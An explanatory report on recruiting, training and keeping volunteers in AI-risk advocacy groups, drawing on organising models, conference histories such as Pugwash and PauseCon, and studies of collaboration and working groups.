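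AI groups such as PauseAI could test different welcome messages on newcomers. J-PAL's *Mobilizing Group Membership* describes a similar test, in which researchers invited 280 people to join a section of a professional association. They randomly assigned each person to receive an impersonal email, a personalised one, or a personalised one that also mentioned that the person had signed a petition supporting the section but not yet joined.

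With about 93 people per message, a test like this would usually miss any increase smaller than one from 10% to about 25%. The 681 people who signed up to PauseAI in one week would have made two groups of about 340, enough to detect an increase from 10% to 18%. A surge in sign-ups is therefore a good time to run a test, though people who join in an alarming week may respond differently from those who join at other times.

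### The snowflake model

In the snowflake model, an organisation's employees look for volunteers who could lead and teach them how to do it, and each of these leaders then builds a team. In a diagram of the model, a staff member is in the middle with leaders around them, and each leader is surrounded by volunteers, like the branches of a snowflake.

Suppose one staff member supports five leaders, who each lead five volunteers, so the snowflake contains 30 people besides her. If everyone needs half an hour of individual attention a week, she spends two and a half hours with her five leaders, and each leader spends the same with their team. Without leaders, she would need 15 hours a week to talk to all 30. Volunteers also get to know someone who has time for them, and if one leader quits, the staff member has to take over only five volunteers until she finds a replacement.

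The model is closely associated with Marshall Ganz, the Harvard lecturer who worked on the Sierra Club study. Ganz left Harvard as a student to volunteer in Mississippi in the summer of 1964, which McAdam later studied, and then spent 16 years organising with the United Farm Workers, a Californian union. In 2007 he helped design workshops that trained supporters of Barack Obama's presidential campaign to tell their own stories and work in teams.

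During Obama's 2008 campaign, paid organisers recruited neighbourhood team leaders, whose teams telephoned voters and knocked on doors. His campaigns had 2.2 million volunteers, according to the subtitle of another book by Han, *Groundbreakers* (listed in New Books Network's *How Organizations Develop Activists*). Like PauseAI's count of its supporters, that total doesn't separate team leaders from people who helped once.

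Obama's campaign also had hundreds of millions of dollars to spend, thousands of paid organisers and an election date that everyone knew, advantages that no AI group has. But in 2010 Ganz complained that Obama had demobilised his grassroots organisation after winning. The model had helped build teams quickly, but many of them depended on a national organisation that no longer needed them in the same way.

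Humans in Control uses the same model for its 2028 election campaign. It trains volunteer leaders in states likely to hold early primaries, where parties choose their candidates, and runs remote teams for people elsewhere. It especially seeks students, parents, and people in smaller cities or rural areas. It wants volunteers who can give time regularly and take responsibility for a team or project, so it asks for more at the start than a petition does.

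The group planned a national day of action, called AI Reality Check, for 14 November 2026, with volunteers in towns and cities across the country hosting a presentation on AI risks. NHPR's *AI Reality Check*, an event listing from New Hampshire's public radio station, described a short talk in plain language with practical ways to take action, and said people needed no expertise. A ready-made talk makes hosting a manageable first responsibility, because the host doesn't have to become an expert on AI first.

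No results from the day were publicly known by late November. The number of events would show how many volunteers had taken on a responsibility, and attendance would show how many people they had reached, but neither would show whether the snowflake model was working. Humans in Control wants to know whether volunteers stay involved, take meaningful responsibility and build teams that continue without close staff direction. A good sign would be hosts who organise a second event without a reminder from staff, with help from people they met at the first.

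### When organisers multiply

Da Rui and Fournes describe an approach similar to the snowflake, which they call "recursive organising" and trace to the civil rights organiser Ella Baker. Each organiser trains others, who train others in turn. Da Rui and Fournes expect this to multiply PauseAI's capacity without central hiring, but it will do so only if enough trainees become organisers and stay:

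organisers in the next generation = organisers now × people each trains × share who become organisers and stay

A generation here means the time from becoming an organiser to leaving the role, when successors take over. If organisers each produce one lasting successor on average, their number stays the same from one generation to the next. It grows if the average is higher and shrinks if it is lower.

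In this invented example, two groups each start with 20 organisers, and every organiser trains four people. In the growing group, 30% of trainees become organisers and stay, so each organiser produces an average of 1.2 successors. In the shrinking group, 20% do, so the average is 0.8. The last column shows the shrinking group with paid staff, who recruit and train another ten lasting organisers every generation.

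| Generation | Growing group | Shrinking group | Shrinking group with staff recruits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 24 | 16 | 26 |
| 2 | 29 | 13 | 31 |
| 3 | 35 | 10 | 35 |
| 4 | 41 | 8 | 38 |
| 5 | 50 | 7 | 40 |

After five generations, the growing group has seven times as many organisers as the shrinking group, although only one more in every ten of its trainees stayed. The group whose staff bring in recruits looks as healthy as the growing group for three generations, but its growth is slowing and it will never exceed 50 organisers. If the staff lost their funding after generation 5, the group would fall from 40 organisers to about 20 within three generations. To avoid being misled, a group with paid staff should record who trained each new organiser.

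Training more people doesn't always help, because an organiser's time is limited. If she took on eight trainees instead of four and the share who stayed fell from 30% to 10%, she would have 0.8 successors on average instead of 1.2. She might do better to train three people well, as long as more than one of them stays.

Keeping even a third of them could be difficult. In a field experiment in India, the Aam Aadmi Party gained about 7.5 new members for every 1,000 recruitment pamphlets it distributed. Three years later, about 1.6 of them (roughly 21%) were still involved. At that rate, an organiser would need to train about five people to replace herself. Personal training may keep more people than a pamphlet does, but organising is also more demanding than involvement in a party. Da Rui and Fournes believe that volunteers who join through recursive organising tend to stay because they own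 a clearly defined piece of work, though they give no retention figures.

Growth also depends on the length of a generation. If each organiser leaves 1.2 successors every six months, the number of organisers doubles in about two years, but if a generation takes a year, doubling takes nearly four. Humans in Control had about two years between its day of action and the 2028 election. It acknowledges that in-person organising may grow too slowly to matter by then, which is one reason it also builds remote teams.

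### Starting a local group and keeping it alive

PauseAI asks anyone starting a local group to set up a chat group, link to it on PauseAI's Discord server, find a partner, get some training and contact the national group if there is one. It also warns against acting without a plan. A sample plan sets targets of ten newspaper articles and letters, and of 50 phone calls and 50 letters to Congress, so the group can track its progress.

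PauseAI Germany gives founders more help. Once a possible leader comes forward, a full-time volunteer for local groups plans the first event with people in the city, then travels there to help them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins the monthly call for local groups. The national chapter offers topics and actions for later meetings, but many groups prefer to try their own ideas. The chapter can then repeat the successful ones elsewhere.

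A visitor from outside the city should make a new leader's first few weeks much easier. The visitor can show her how to run a meeting, so she doesn't have to work that out while also wondering whether anyone will come. Members also meet the visitor, so they have another person to contact if the leader disappears.

Da Rui and Fournes write that the German chapter makes sure a group remains stable even if its leader has to leave, but they don't explain exactly how. The monthly call probably helps, because the chapter can notice that a group is struggling before it stops meeting. The supply of topics would also let another member run the next meeting without much preparation. But the arrangement depends heavily on the volunteer who supports all the groups, and every group would lose its main contact if she left. The chapter gained another full-time organiser in 2026, which would reduce this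 risk if the two shared the work.

Having a second leader is the simplest protection for a group. If each leader has a 25% chance of leaving within a year, adding a second reduces the group's chance of losing all its leadership in that time from 25% to about 6%, even if nobody replaces the first to leave. This assumes the two decide independently. The protection is weaker if they are a couple or graduate from the same university in the same summer, because they may leave together. PauseAI's advice to find a partner is therefore more effective if the partner comes from a different part of the founder's life.

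PauseAI US planned to grow much faster than either of these approaches had yet been shown to allow. According to a volunteer who attended its conference in Washington, it aimed to increase its local groups from about 30 to about 75 in 2026, which would mean adding nearly four a month. The volunteer described this as roughly doubling, but 75 is two and a half times 30.

That assumes no group closes. If a fifth of both the existing and the new groups closed during the year, 24 of the original 30 would survive. PauseAI US would then need 51 surviving new groups, so it would have to start about 64, or more than five a month.

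Each of these groups also needs a leader. PauseAI US advertised for volunteers who knew about AI governance and could give five to ten hours a week. It also offered a summer internship with similar duties and regular skills workshops. Internships are a good way to train students, but an intern who starts a group in June may return to university in another city in September, so she would need to find a successor almost as soon as she began.

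PauseAI US has three employees, and supporting 75 groups would take up much of their time. Half-hour calls with every group leader would take about 38 hours a week, or one full-time job. If 15 experienced volunteers each supported five groups, the staff could call those volunteers instead, which would take seven and a half hours a week. PauseAI US would first have to find and train these volunteers.

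It is unclear whether PauseAI US was close to its target, because no later count of its groups was publicly known by late November 2026. A count of chat groups or names on a map would include groups that had stopped meeting. A better count would include only groups that had met in the past three months, and would separately list those that had survived a change of leader.

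## What symposia and conferences achieve

A welcome call can give a newcomer her first task. A conference takes far more time and money, but it can introduce her to sixty people who already run local groups. A symposium is a meeting, in person or in writing, at which invited contributors and participants discuss a set question. Conferences are usually larger and cover several questions.

At symposia and conferences, people can meet each other, agree on a shared position, learn skills or start new projects. Organisers should plan differently depending on which of these they want.

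| Intended result | Whom to invite | Format | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions | People with related interests who don't yet work together | Small groups with plenty of time to talk | A reason to speak again soon |
| A shared position | People whose agreement would surprise outsiders | Private discussion of a draft text | Publishing the text and collecting signatures |
| Skills | People who will soon need them | Practice, with advice from someone experienced | A real occasion to use them |
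| New projects | People with time to start something | Time to form teams and choose leaders | A date by which each leader reports back |

The aims of a conference can conflict. Rivals may speak more freely in private, for example, but worried members of the public can't join a private meeting. A day of famous speakers attracts a crowd but leaves little time for practice.

### Pugwash and the nuclear scientists

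In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, signed by Albert Einstein shortly before his death, that called on scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton offered to host them in his birthplace, the fishing village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists came in July 1957, according to British Pugwash's *What is Pugwash?*. Seven were from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, and the rest from seven other countries.

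Many of the 22 people at the Pugwash conference had been worried about nuclear weapons for years. Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* traces this concern to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Scientists at its Chicago branch formed a committee to consider the consequences of using the bomb. Leo Szilard, a leading member of that committee, attended the Pugwash conference twelve years later. Its organisers therefore didn't have to persuade their guests that the danger was real. Other scientists refused to take part in anything so political because they thought it improper for a scientist to take a public stand.

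The organisers invited people as individuals rather than as government representatives, and kept reporters out. According to Scientific Russia, a science news site, participants waited until a conference closed to tell journalists which issues they had discussed. A Soviet physicist and an American could therefore explore a compromise that Moscow had never offered, and neither would be committing their government to anything.

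The participants' independence had limits. Soviet scientists needed official permission to travel, and Scientific Russia lists an administrator from the Soviet Academy of Sciences, Vladimir Pavlichenko, among the participants in 1957. These official ties made the Soviet guests less free to speak than complete outsiders would have been, but they also gave the meeting more influence, because what the guests heard was likely to reach their government.

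After the first Pugwash conference, the participants set up a small Continuing Committee, which included Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, to arrange more. Scientists who had attended now had a committee that might invite them back, and a second conference took place in Quebec in spring 1958. Pugwash later added national groups, in more than 30 countries by British Pugwash's count, and smaller study groups that worked on particular problems between conferences. Groups for students and young people followed from 1979.

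By September 2002 there had been more than 275 Pugwash conferences, symposia and workshops, with a total attendance of over 4,000, according to the Nobel Prize's *Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*. The average meeting had about 15 people if that total counts every visit. If it counts each person only once, the meetings were larger and many people came back, which would be better evidence that Pugwash kept scientists involved. The total alone doesn't show which way people were counted.

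Historians give the Pugwash conferences some credit for Cold War arms control, though it is hard to say how much. At the 1962 conference in London, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed using sealed automatic stations, known as "black boxes", to detect underground nuclear tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 did not cover underground tests, so it made no use of the stations.

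The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between Soviet and American scientists, including those at Pugwash, helped change Soviet thinking about missile defence before the 1972 treaty limiting it. In 1967 two Frenchmen used Pugwash connections to carry messages between Washington and Hanoi about ending the Vietnam War, but no talks resulted. Helmut Schmidt and Mikhail Gorbachev later called Pugwash's work useful. The organisation shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Rotblat.

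None of this shows what would have happened without Pugwash. Governments had their own scientific advisers and official talks, and some of the people involved also attended Pugwash meetings. The case for Pugwash's influence is strongest where historians can trace a particular idea or message from a meeting to a decision-maker. Even in those cases, influence could be slow, as Pugwash had been meeting for five years before the black-box proposal reached Khrushchev.

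### Puerto Rico, Asilomar and the International Dialogues

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet people who were worried about superintelligence. Many of the researchers had regarded that worry as science fiction. The organisers kept journalists away and asked participants not to reveal who had said what. The meeting led to an open letter calling for research on making AI safe and beneficial, with a list of possible topics. Within days Elon Musk pledged $10 million for such research, and that July the institute awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 projects.

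The grants let researchers who hadn't been in San Juan take part, since they could read the list of topics and apply. The meeting's effect on the field is less certain. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of AI safety (Burden et al., 2023), traces the new talent and funding of that period to the attention that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and rapid advances in AI had attracted. Musk had been warning about AI for months before the conference, so he might have paid for research anyway, but he would still have needed someone to run the programme and scientists willing to apply.

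At the institute's next large meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, participants mainly tried to agree on a position. Organisers collected principles from earlier reports, asked participants about them beforehand, and had small groups discuss and rewrite them. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Thousands of people, including the heads of leading AI companies, later signed the list.

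Requiring 90% approval for each principle makes a list hard to dismiss as the view of a faction. It also gives authors a strong reason to word things cautiously, because any eleven of 100 voters can remove a principle. Under one principle, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus. Both someone who expects superintelligence in five years and someone who doubts it will ever arrive can sign that. Under another, developers should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety, but it doesn't specify who would organise this or when, and the companies whose leaders signed went on competing.

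The International Dialogues on AI Safety resemble the Pugwash conferences. They bring together a small number of senior scientists from China, North America and Europe, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. The first took place near Oxford in October 2023, and others followed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Each produced a short public statement. In Beijing, the scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval.

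Agreement between Chinese and Western scientists is worth publicising because many politicians assume that China and the West can't cooperate on AI. Repeated meetings also let participants return to a disagreement a few months later, which they can't do at a single conference. So far, the dialogues' clearest results are statements and relationships. To claim more, their supporters would need a proposal like the black boxes, which outsiders could trace from the meeting to a government's position.

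Very few people can attend any of these meetings. This suits their purpose, because an agreement among unknown enthusiasts would carry little weight, but it means the meetings recruit ordinary supporters only indirectly, through news coverage.

### PauseCon in London, Brussels and Washington

The first PauseCon, in London in June 2025, brought together around 60 PauseAI volunteers from several countries for training in organising and communication. Guests included Connor Leahy, an AI researcher turned campaigner, and Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. The event gave many volunteers who had known one another only on Discord their first chance to meet in person.

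PauseAI UK, which ran the first PauseCon for PauseAI Global, attributes two later projects to it. German volunteers went home with renewed purpose and organised a petition that 150 professors signed. Another participant, Didier Coeurnelle, decided to start and pay for a second PauseCon, in Brussels. His decision is the better evidence of the conference's influence, because he probably wouldn't have made it without the first PauseCon. The German group already existed and might have organised a petition that year anyway.

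The Brussels conference, in February 2026, had two days of workshops for organisers, then a public day in the European Parliament. Speakers on the public day included the AI researcher Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, one of the lead negotiators of the European Union's AI Act. PauseAI UK gives no attendance figure. It says that participants began many projects over the weekend, and that several later met their own members of the European Parliament to follow up. Those meetings are a good sign, because participants had to use their training after the conference was over. The projects are weaker evidence without a count of how many were still going in the summer.

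PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington in 2026, where volunteers went from training to practice within a couple of days. They made signs, heard from local organisers and attended a lobbying workshop. The organisers had scheduled meetings with congressional offices for at least 60 people. The event also included a protest outside the Capitol. Some participants came from as far away as Idaho and Alaska.

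A MIRI employee who took part in a personal capacity described what people gained from meeting one another. One organiser had recruited by talking to people queuing for a music festival, and others immediately planned to do the same. The MIRI employee showed PauseAI US's organising director a graphic of statements about AI risk by politicians of both parties. The director wished he had seen it before preparing the folders for the meetings, so they printed a copy and took it to a congressional office together, where one explained the technology and the other the policy. The two organisations could have shared the graphic without a conference, but nobody had done so until then.

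The same participant regretted getting little practice in arranging meetings, which they thought was one of the hardest parts of lobbying. PauseAI US had arranged the meetings centrally, which was surely sensible for a two-day visit. But a volunteer who has learned how to speak to a legislator's staff, but not how to get an appointment, may be unable to lobby again at home. One remedy would be to have each volunteer book a second meeting, at the legislator's local office, before leaving Washington.

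It was also hard to tell how the meetings had gone, because congressional staff are polite to everyone. Two volunteers from New Jersey left with a possible lead to at least two more offices. The organisers told everyone to treat the visits as a beginning and to follow up. By late November there was no public count of how many had followed up.

### Discussions without a next step

In *The conversation continues* (2024), the futurist David Wood summarised a round table on how to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe, held on the second day of the Beneficial General Intelligence summit in early 2024. The organisers had set the same topic on the first day, but only Wood and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy returned for the second discussion. The other six participants were new.

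The group considered whether to promise an AI that humans would never switch it off, whether several superintelligent AIs would keep one another in check, and whether drugs or meditation could make people wiser. Two of the ten items in Wood's summary repeated points from the day before. Wood concluded that the two groups found several possible solutions, but that imposing them on every developer in the world seemed impossible. His notes are clear and publicly available, but they don't name anyone who agreed to do anything afterwards.

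New people can improve a discussion by questioning what the last group took for granted. But if a round table is meant to produce a project, most of its members should return the next day and spend the last half hour deciding who will do what. At this summit, eight people could each have left with a small task, such as finding out how inspectors enforce an existing arms treaty. The round tables had a topic but no defined task, named lead or expected result, so they were not working groups as defined here.

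Online discussions are much cheaper than conferences. In March 2025 the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, held a written symposium on whether it is better to reduce the chance of human extinction or to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Five guests, including the philosopher William MacAskill and a donor to PauseAI, answered questions in the comments for two hours, and any user could join in.

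The format worked well for finding out where people disagreed. One participant thought this century was more likely to bring a lasting "lock-in" of values or institutions than human extinction, and another thought extinction at least as likely. They also noticed that they might mean different things by lock-in. Readers can still go through the exchange line by line, whereas in a lecture hall it would have been over in a minute. But the participants did not try to agree on a statement, and a reader who found the debate persuasive had no obvious next step. The organisers called it an experiment and asked for feedback, so they may not have wanted to offer a next step.

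Meeting in person doesn't guarantee results. PauseAI has admitted that its first team retreat had no clear outputs. A few days in the same house may still help a remote team work together better, but if that is the purpose, organisers should say so beforehand and check later whether it did.

### Do meetings create collaborations?

People who meet at conferences often work together later. Many would have done so anyway, since they share interests and friends. To measure the effect of the conference itself, researchers need cases where some people missed it for reasons unrelated to their interests.

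In 2012, a hurricane led the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to begin, when the programme was already public. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Leon and McQuillin used conference programmes from 2009 to 2012 to see how often people listed for the same meeting later wrote a paper together. They compared the association's meetings with a similar conference in the Midwest, which was not cancelled. For example, if joint work had fallen by one percentage point at the Midwest conference in 2012 and by three at the cancelled one, they would have attributed the extra two points to the cancellation.

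Cancelling the conference reduced a person's chance of writing with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. A simpler calculation suggests that 76 collaborating pairs were lost, or one for every 55 of the roughly 4,200 people listed in the programme. The true effect may be somewhat larger, because the researchers had to include co-authors who had never planned to travel.

The loss of joint work was concentrated among people at different institutions, who had fewer other chances to meet. People with papers on the same broad theme also seemed to lose a lot of it, but sharing a session made no detectable difference. That makes sense if people mostly listen during sessions and talk in the corridor afterwards.

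Campos and colleagues found no detectable change in the total number of papers people published. Some people seem to have found other co-authors instead. The conference may still have led to better partnerships, since papers by pairs whose meeting went ahead appeared in journals ranked about five places higher on average. De Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the same cancellation in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* to estimate that presenting an article raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points.

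*A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, by Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, describes an experiment with a much shorter meeting at Harvard Medical School. The researchers worked with a programme that offered $50,000 grants for new uses of medical imaging. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia in early 2012 or join someone who had. Each evening the researchers randomly divided participants among four rooms. For 90 minutes, half the people in a room stood beside posters of their ideas while the other half walked around and talked to them, and then they swapped.

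| Pairs who attended on the same evening | Number of pairs | Applied together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same room | 6,702 | 19 (0.28%) |
| Different rooms | 19,962 | 33 (0.17%) |

Sharing a room made a given pair about 75% more likely to apply together. Nineteen pairs who had shared a room did so, compared with about eleven who would have anyway, so the rooms produced roughly eight extra partnerships. The 402 participants spent a combined total of about 600 hours in those rooms, or 75 hours for each extra pair. With such small numbers the result could be due to chance, and it was statistically significant only at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the method.

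All participants later received a booklet with everyone's contact details and poster, so those in different rooms could easily have found each other, but few did. This suggests that a contact list is a poor substitute for a conversation. Sharing a room helped most when people worked in the same clinical area. Every application needed at least two people and was due about five weeks later, so participants had a strong reason to find a partner quickly. An AI group could create a similar reason by offering small grants to new teams, with a deadline a month after the event.

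Existing ties still mattered far more than sharing a room. Pairs who had published together were about 12 percentage points more likely to apply together, compared with 0.12 points for pairs who shared a room. Conferences are a slow way to get people who already know each other to cooperate, but they may be one of the few ways to start cooperation between strangers.

In *Engineering serendipity* (2020), Lane, Ganguli and colleagues followed people from the same symposia for six years. Some had worn electronic badges that recorded whom they talked to. Pairs who shared some interests went on to write more papers together, an estimated 1.2 more, while pairs from the same field wrote fewer together and cited each other less. So few pairs worked together at all that 1.2 can hardly be an average for everyone who met, which makes the direction of the estimate more useful than its size. Lane and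 colleagues think people from the same field may see each other as competitors. An organiser might seat a trade unionist who worries about automation beside a researcher who worries about extinction, provided they have enough in common to talk about.

These studies measured papers and grant applications, which academics have strong career reasons to produce. Volunteers who meet at PauseCon have no such reason to stay in touch, but lobbying a politician together takes less time than writing a paper. The percentages therefore can't predict what PauseCon achieves, but they show that one meeting can create partnerships and that most pairs who meet never work together.

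### Why attendees give conferences too much credit

Around 16% of the political scientists later wrote a paper with someone listed for the same conference, but the conference accounted for only about 2.4 of those 16 percentage points. Many of these coauthors might still have mentioned the conference if a survey had asked how they came to work together. Attributing every later collaboration to it would have exaggerated its effect more than sixfold. At Harvard, attributing all 19 partnerships to the rooms, instead of eight, would have more than doubled the rooms' apparent effect.

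The effect of campaign conferences is probably even harder to measure, because they attract the keenest members. Someone who flies from Alaska to Washington to lobby Congress would probably have done something about AI that spring even if PauseAI US had cancelled the conference. She may sincerely say that it inspired her next project, but she can't know what she would have done without it.

The MIRI employee's account appeared about a week after PauseCon and described feeling full of hope and pride. Those feelings are a benefit and may help people stay, but a week is too soon to know whether anyone will keep the promises they made. Organisers also tend to report the projects that succeeded. If participants in Brussels started twenty projects and three survived, a report describing only those three would be accurate but misleading.

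Projects started at a conference can also replace work that attendees were already doing. For example, a volunteer might come home excited about a national petition and stop running her local group's monthly meeting. A list of projects started at the conference would include the petition without showing that the local group had lost an organiser.

### What to record afterwards

Organisers should start asking participants questions before the event. They can ask each person what she already plans to do in the next three months, which other participants she knows and what she has done for the group recently. Without those answers, they can't tell afterwards which projects and acquaintances are new.

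| Time after the event | What to record |
|---|---|
| One month | Whom she has contacted since, what she promised to do and whether she has done it |
| Three months | Which new projects are active, who leads each one, and whether she has used a new skill without help |
| Twelve months | Whether she is still an active member, whom she still works with, and which projects have finished or stopped |

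A follow-up after one month lets organisers remind people of forgotten promises while there is still time to keep them. By three months most of the excitement has gone, so a project that is still active probably has someone looking after it. The answers at twelve months show whether the event helped keep people involved. If the meeting produced a joint statement, organisers should also record who has used it by then, since the number of signatures only shows how many people agreed with it. For example, a minister may have quoted it, or a signatory may have raised it with her employer.

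To measure what an event achieved, organisers need to account for everyone who came. Suppose 60 people attend and 30 answer a survey three months later, of whom 15 have started a project. The share of all attendees who started one could be anywhere from 25%, if none of the others did, to 75%, if they all did. It is probably below half, since people with good news are more likely to reply. Phoning ten of the people who didn't answer would narrow the range considerably.

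A lottery for places, like the one suggested for oversubscribed courses, would be even more valuable. Suppose 120 people apply for 60 places, and a year later 30 of the 60 who won a place are active, as are 24 of the 60 who didn't. The conference would seem to have kept six people active rather than 30, and a difference that small could be chance. PauseAI could reserve a few places for speakers and people it particularly needs.

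Organisers of an event with room for everyone can copy the Harvard experiment by assigning seats at random. A PauseCon of 60 people has 1,770 possible pairs. With four tables of 15, 420 of those pairs will share a table and 1,350 won't. Three months later, the organisers can check whether people who shared a table are more likely to be working together. They only need to keep a list of who sat where. Random seating also stops old friends from spending the whole weekend at the same table.

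## How working groups keep people involved

A working group is a small team with a defined task, a named lead and an expected result. Two volunteers who meet at a conference may promise to do something about AI together and never speak again, but they have a better reason to stay in touch if a working group gives them a job to finish.

If a member of a five-person working group misses a meeting, the other four will notice, whereas someone on a mailing list of 5,000 people can stop opening the emails without anyone noticing. Another member may be unable to start his part until she has finished hers. She can also see how much work remains and knows that she isn't committing herself forever.

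### Why people do more in small groups

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson asked why people who share an interest often fail to act on it. If a campaign saves a library, every reader benefits, including those who did nothing. A self-interested person will therefore help only if her help is worth more to her than it costs. In simplified form, the condition is:

value of success to her × increase in the chance of success from her help > cost of helping

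Suppose, with invented figures, that a resident values keeping the library open at £500 and an evening of her time at £15. As one of 1,000 people writing to the council, she might raise the chance of saving it by 0.01 percentage points, which is worth 5p to her, so she wouldn't give up the evening. As one of five people writing the plan that would keep it open, she might raise the chance by 4 percentage points, which is worth £20, so she would help.

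Members of a small group can also reward one another with friendship and respect, which people who stay at home don't receive. In a sample of committees and similar bodies that Olson cited, those that took action averaged 6.5 members, while those that didn't averaged 14.

Olson mainly had economic interests in mind, and thought his theory less useful for explaining charitable causes. Many people who campaign about superintelligence want to protect strangers as well as themselves. But their free time is limited too, and they would presumably rather spend it where it makes a difference.

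Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell raised another objection in 1988, that a larger group is more likely to contain a few people with enough interest and spare time to do most of the work. An organisation can have the advantages of both large and small groups if it recruits widely and then divides its members into small teams. Olson recognised that a large organisation could use the social pressures of small groups in this way.

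People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, a tendency psychologists call social loafing. In a typical experiment, people clap, shout or list ideas, and some of them believe the researchers will record only their group's total. Steven Karau and Kipling Williams combined 78 studies in *Social Loafing* (1993) and found that working collectively reduced effort by 0.44 standard deviations on average, so the average person working alone tries harder than about two-thirds of people in groups.

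The loss was smaller, or disappeared, when someone could judge each person's contribution, when people cared about the task, and when they didn't expect their colleagues to do it well without them. Karau and Williams concluded that people work hard if they believe their own effort will affect a result they value. An assignment like "Clara will write two paragraphs on existing law by Friday" meets that condition better than "We should all read up on the law".

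Most of these experiments were short, and they measured effort rather than retention. A volunteer who feels watched is more likely to leave than someone in a laboratory. A nervous newcomer might therefore do better with a small first task that one experienced member checks before the whole group sees it.

### The Sierra Club's local groups

Most members of the Sierra Club joined by responding to a letter. The club assigned them to a local group by address, and most never met anyone from it. Around 2003, a typical group had 1,091 members, but only 27 took part in anything, and 15 of those did so regularly. Four gave at least five hours a week.

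The study mentioned earlier, *Leadership, Membership, and Voice* (Andrews, Ganz and colleagues, 2010), draws on interviews with 368 chairs of local groups and state or regional chapters, about 91% of those approached, and written surveys from 1,624 members of the committees that ran them. Its analysis of participation covers about 170 local groups.

The table converts their results into differences between otherwise similar groups. Except in the first row, "more" means one standard deviation above average.

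| Difference between two similar groups | Extra participants | In a group of 27 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Twice as many people giving five hours a week | About 20% | 5 |
| Committee members work together more closely | 11% | 3 |
| More frequent outings | 24% | 6 |
| More favourable local politics | 0% | 0 |

Andrews and colleagues measured teamwork by asking whether committee members shared goals, planned together and held one another to account. Members of closer teams also reported learning more leadership skills. In their abstract, Andrews and colleagues praise leaders who "work independently", but this appears to be a slip, since the results support working interdependently.

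Outings included hikes and trail repair. Andrews and colleagues suggest that outings attracted people because they were clearly defined and people did them together, whereas one person could write a report or lobby a politician alone. The article's text also lists conservation work as a significant predictor of participation, but its table of results does not support that.

Groups with more members on paper had more participants, but the link was too weak to detect once the researchers accounted for the number of people giving five hours a week. This fits Oliver and Marwell's argument well. A large membership seems to help mainly by supplying a few people who will organise things for the rest. Andrews said in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *what makes civic associations work* that these organisers "can't draw on paid incentives to get people to do things".

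The study does not establish cause and effect or whether the same people kept coming. Chairs estimated the number of participants only once, so a group that kept the same 27 members would look the same as one that replaced half of them every year. The committees, with about seven members each, governed their groups indefinitely, so they were not working groups in the strict sense.

### Scientists who keep meeting

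Scientific synthesis groups fit the definition more closely. At the National Center for Ecological Analysis and Synthesis in California, which opened in 1995, small groups of scientists met for several days at a time to answer a question by combining existing data. Between meetings they continued the work remotely.

In *Collaboration and Productivity in Scientific Synthesis* (2011), Stephanie Hampton and John Parker found that groups with more face-to-face contact published more papers. Groups also did better if they included a scientist based at the centre. Groups with members from many institutions had higher output, although this mix usually makes research teams less productive. After taking part, scientists were more likely to collaborate with others.

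A second meeting gives everyone a deadline and lets the group settle disagreements that have built up over email. The resident scientist may keep the work moving while the others are busy with their usual jobs. A volunteer group might benefit similarly from a member with more free time than the rest.

Hampton helped to run the centre, so she had an interest in the result. Successful groups may also have asked for more meetings, which would make the meetings partly a consequence of success. Even a good format doesn't make every group productive. By 2020 a similar institute in Tennessee had supported more than 50 groups, which had published over 300 papers, but about half the groups had produced the vast majority of them.

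### Five people and a six-week briefing

An invented example shows how a working group might run from start to finish. Amina, a member of a local AI group, has a meeting with a state legislator in six weeks. She wants to bring a two-page briefing on whether AI companies should have to report serious incidents.

A two-page briefing is small enough for five people. If each gives three hours a week, they have 90 hours over six weeks. If she had proposed a team to "influence the legislature" instead, its members would not have known where to begin or when they had finished.

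Amina thinks about what the briefing needs before deciding whom to ask. Ben has worked in local government, Clara writes clearly, Dev follows AI news and Elin is good at finding mistakes. Amina asks each of them separately and tells them the date the work will end, because someone who would refuse to join a committee may well agree to six weeks of work.

The group makes Amina its lead, since she arranged the meeting and has time to check on the others' progress. They agree that she can settle arguments about wording but must ask everyone before changing the subject. They then divide the work so that each person produces something another member needs.

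| Week | Result due | Person responsible | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A one-page plan | Amina | Everyone |
| 2 | Notes on existing law and the legislator's votes | Ben | Clara |
| 3 | Short accounts of three AI incidents, with sources | Dev | Clara |
| 4 | A two-page draft | Clara | Elin |
| 5 | A corrected draft, with every claim checked | Elin | Amina |
| 6 | The meeting and a follow-up email | Amina and Ben | The legislator |

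Ben and Dev can both start in the first week. When Dev finishes, he plays the legislator so that Amina and Ben can rehearse. The group has a half-hour call every week, which uses 15 of its 90 hours. Each member says what they have finished, what is late and what they need from someone else. PauseAI recommends much the same for its local groups, and its sample agenda begins with an update from each volunteer.

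Because everyone depends on everyone else, one person can delay the whole briefing. If each of the five has a 10% chance of dropping out, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Amina could reduce the risk by arranging the members in a circle and making each person the deputy for the next. A job would then go undone only if its owner and deputy both left. If people leave independently, the chance of that happening to at least one of the five jobs is under 5%.

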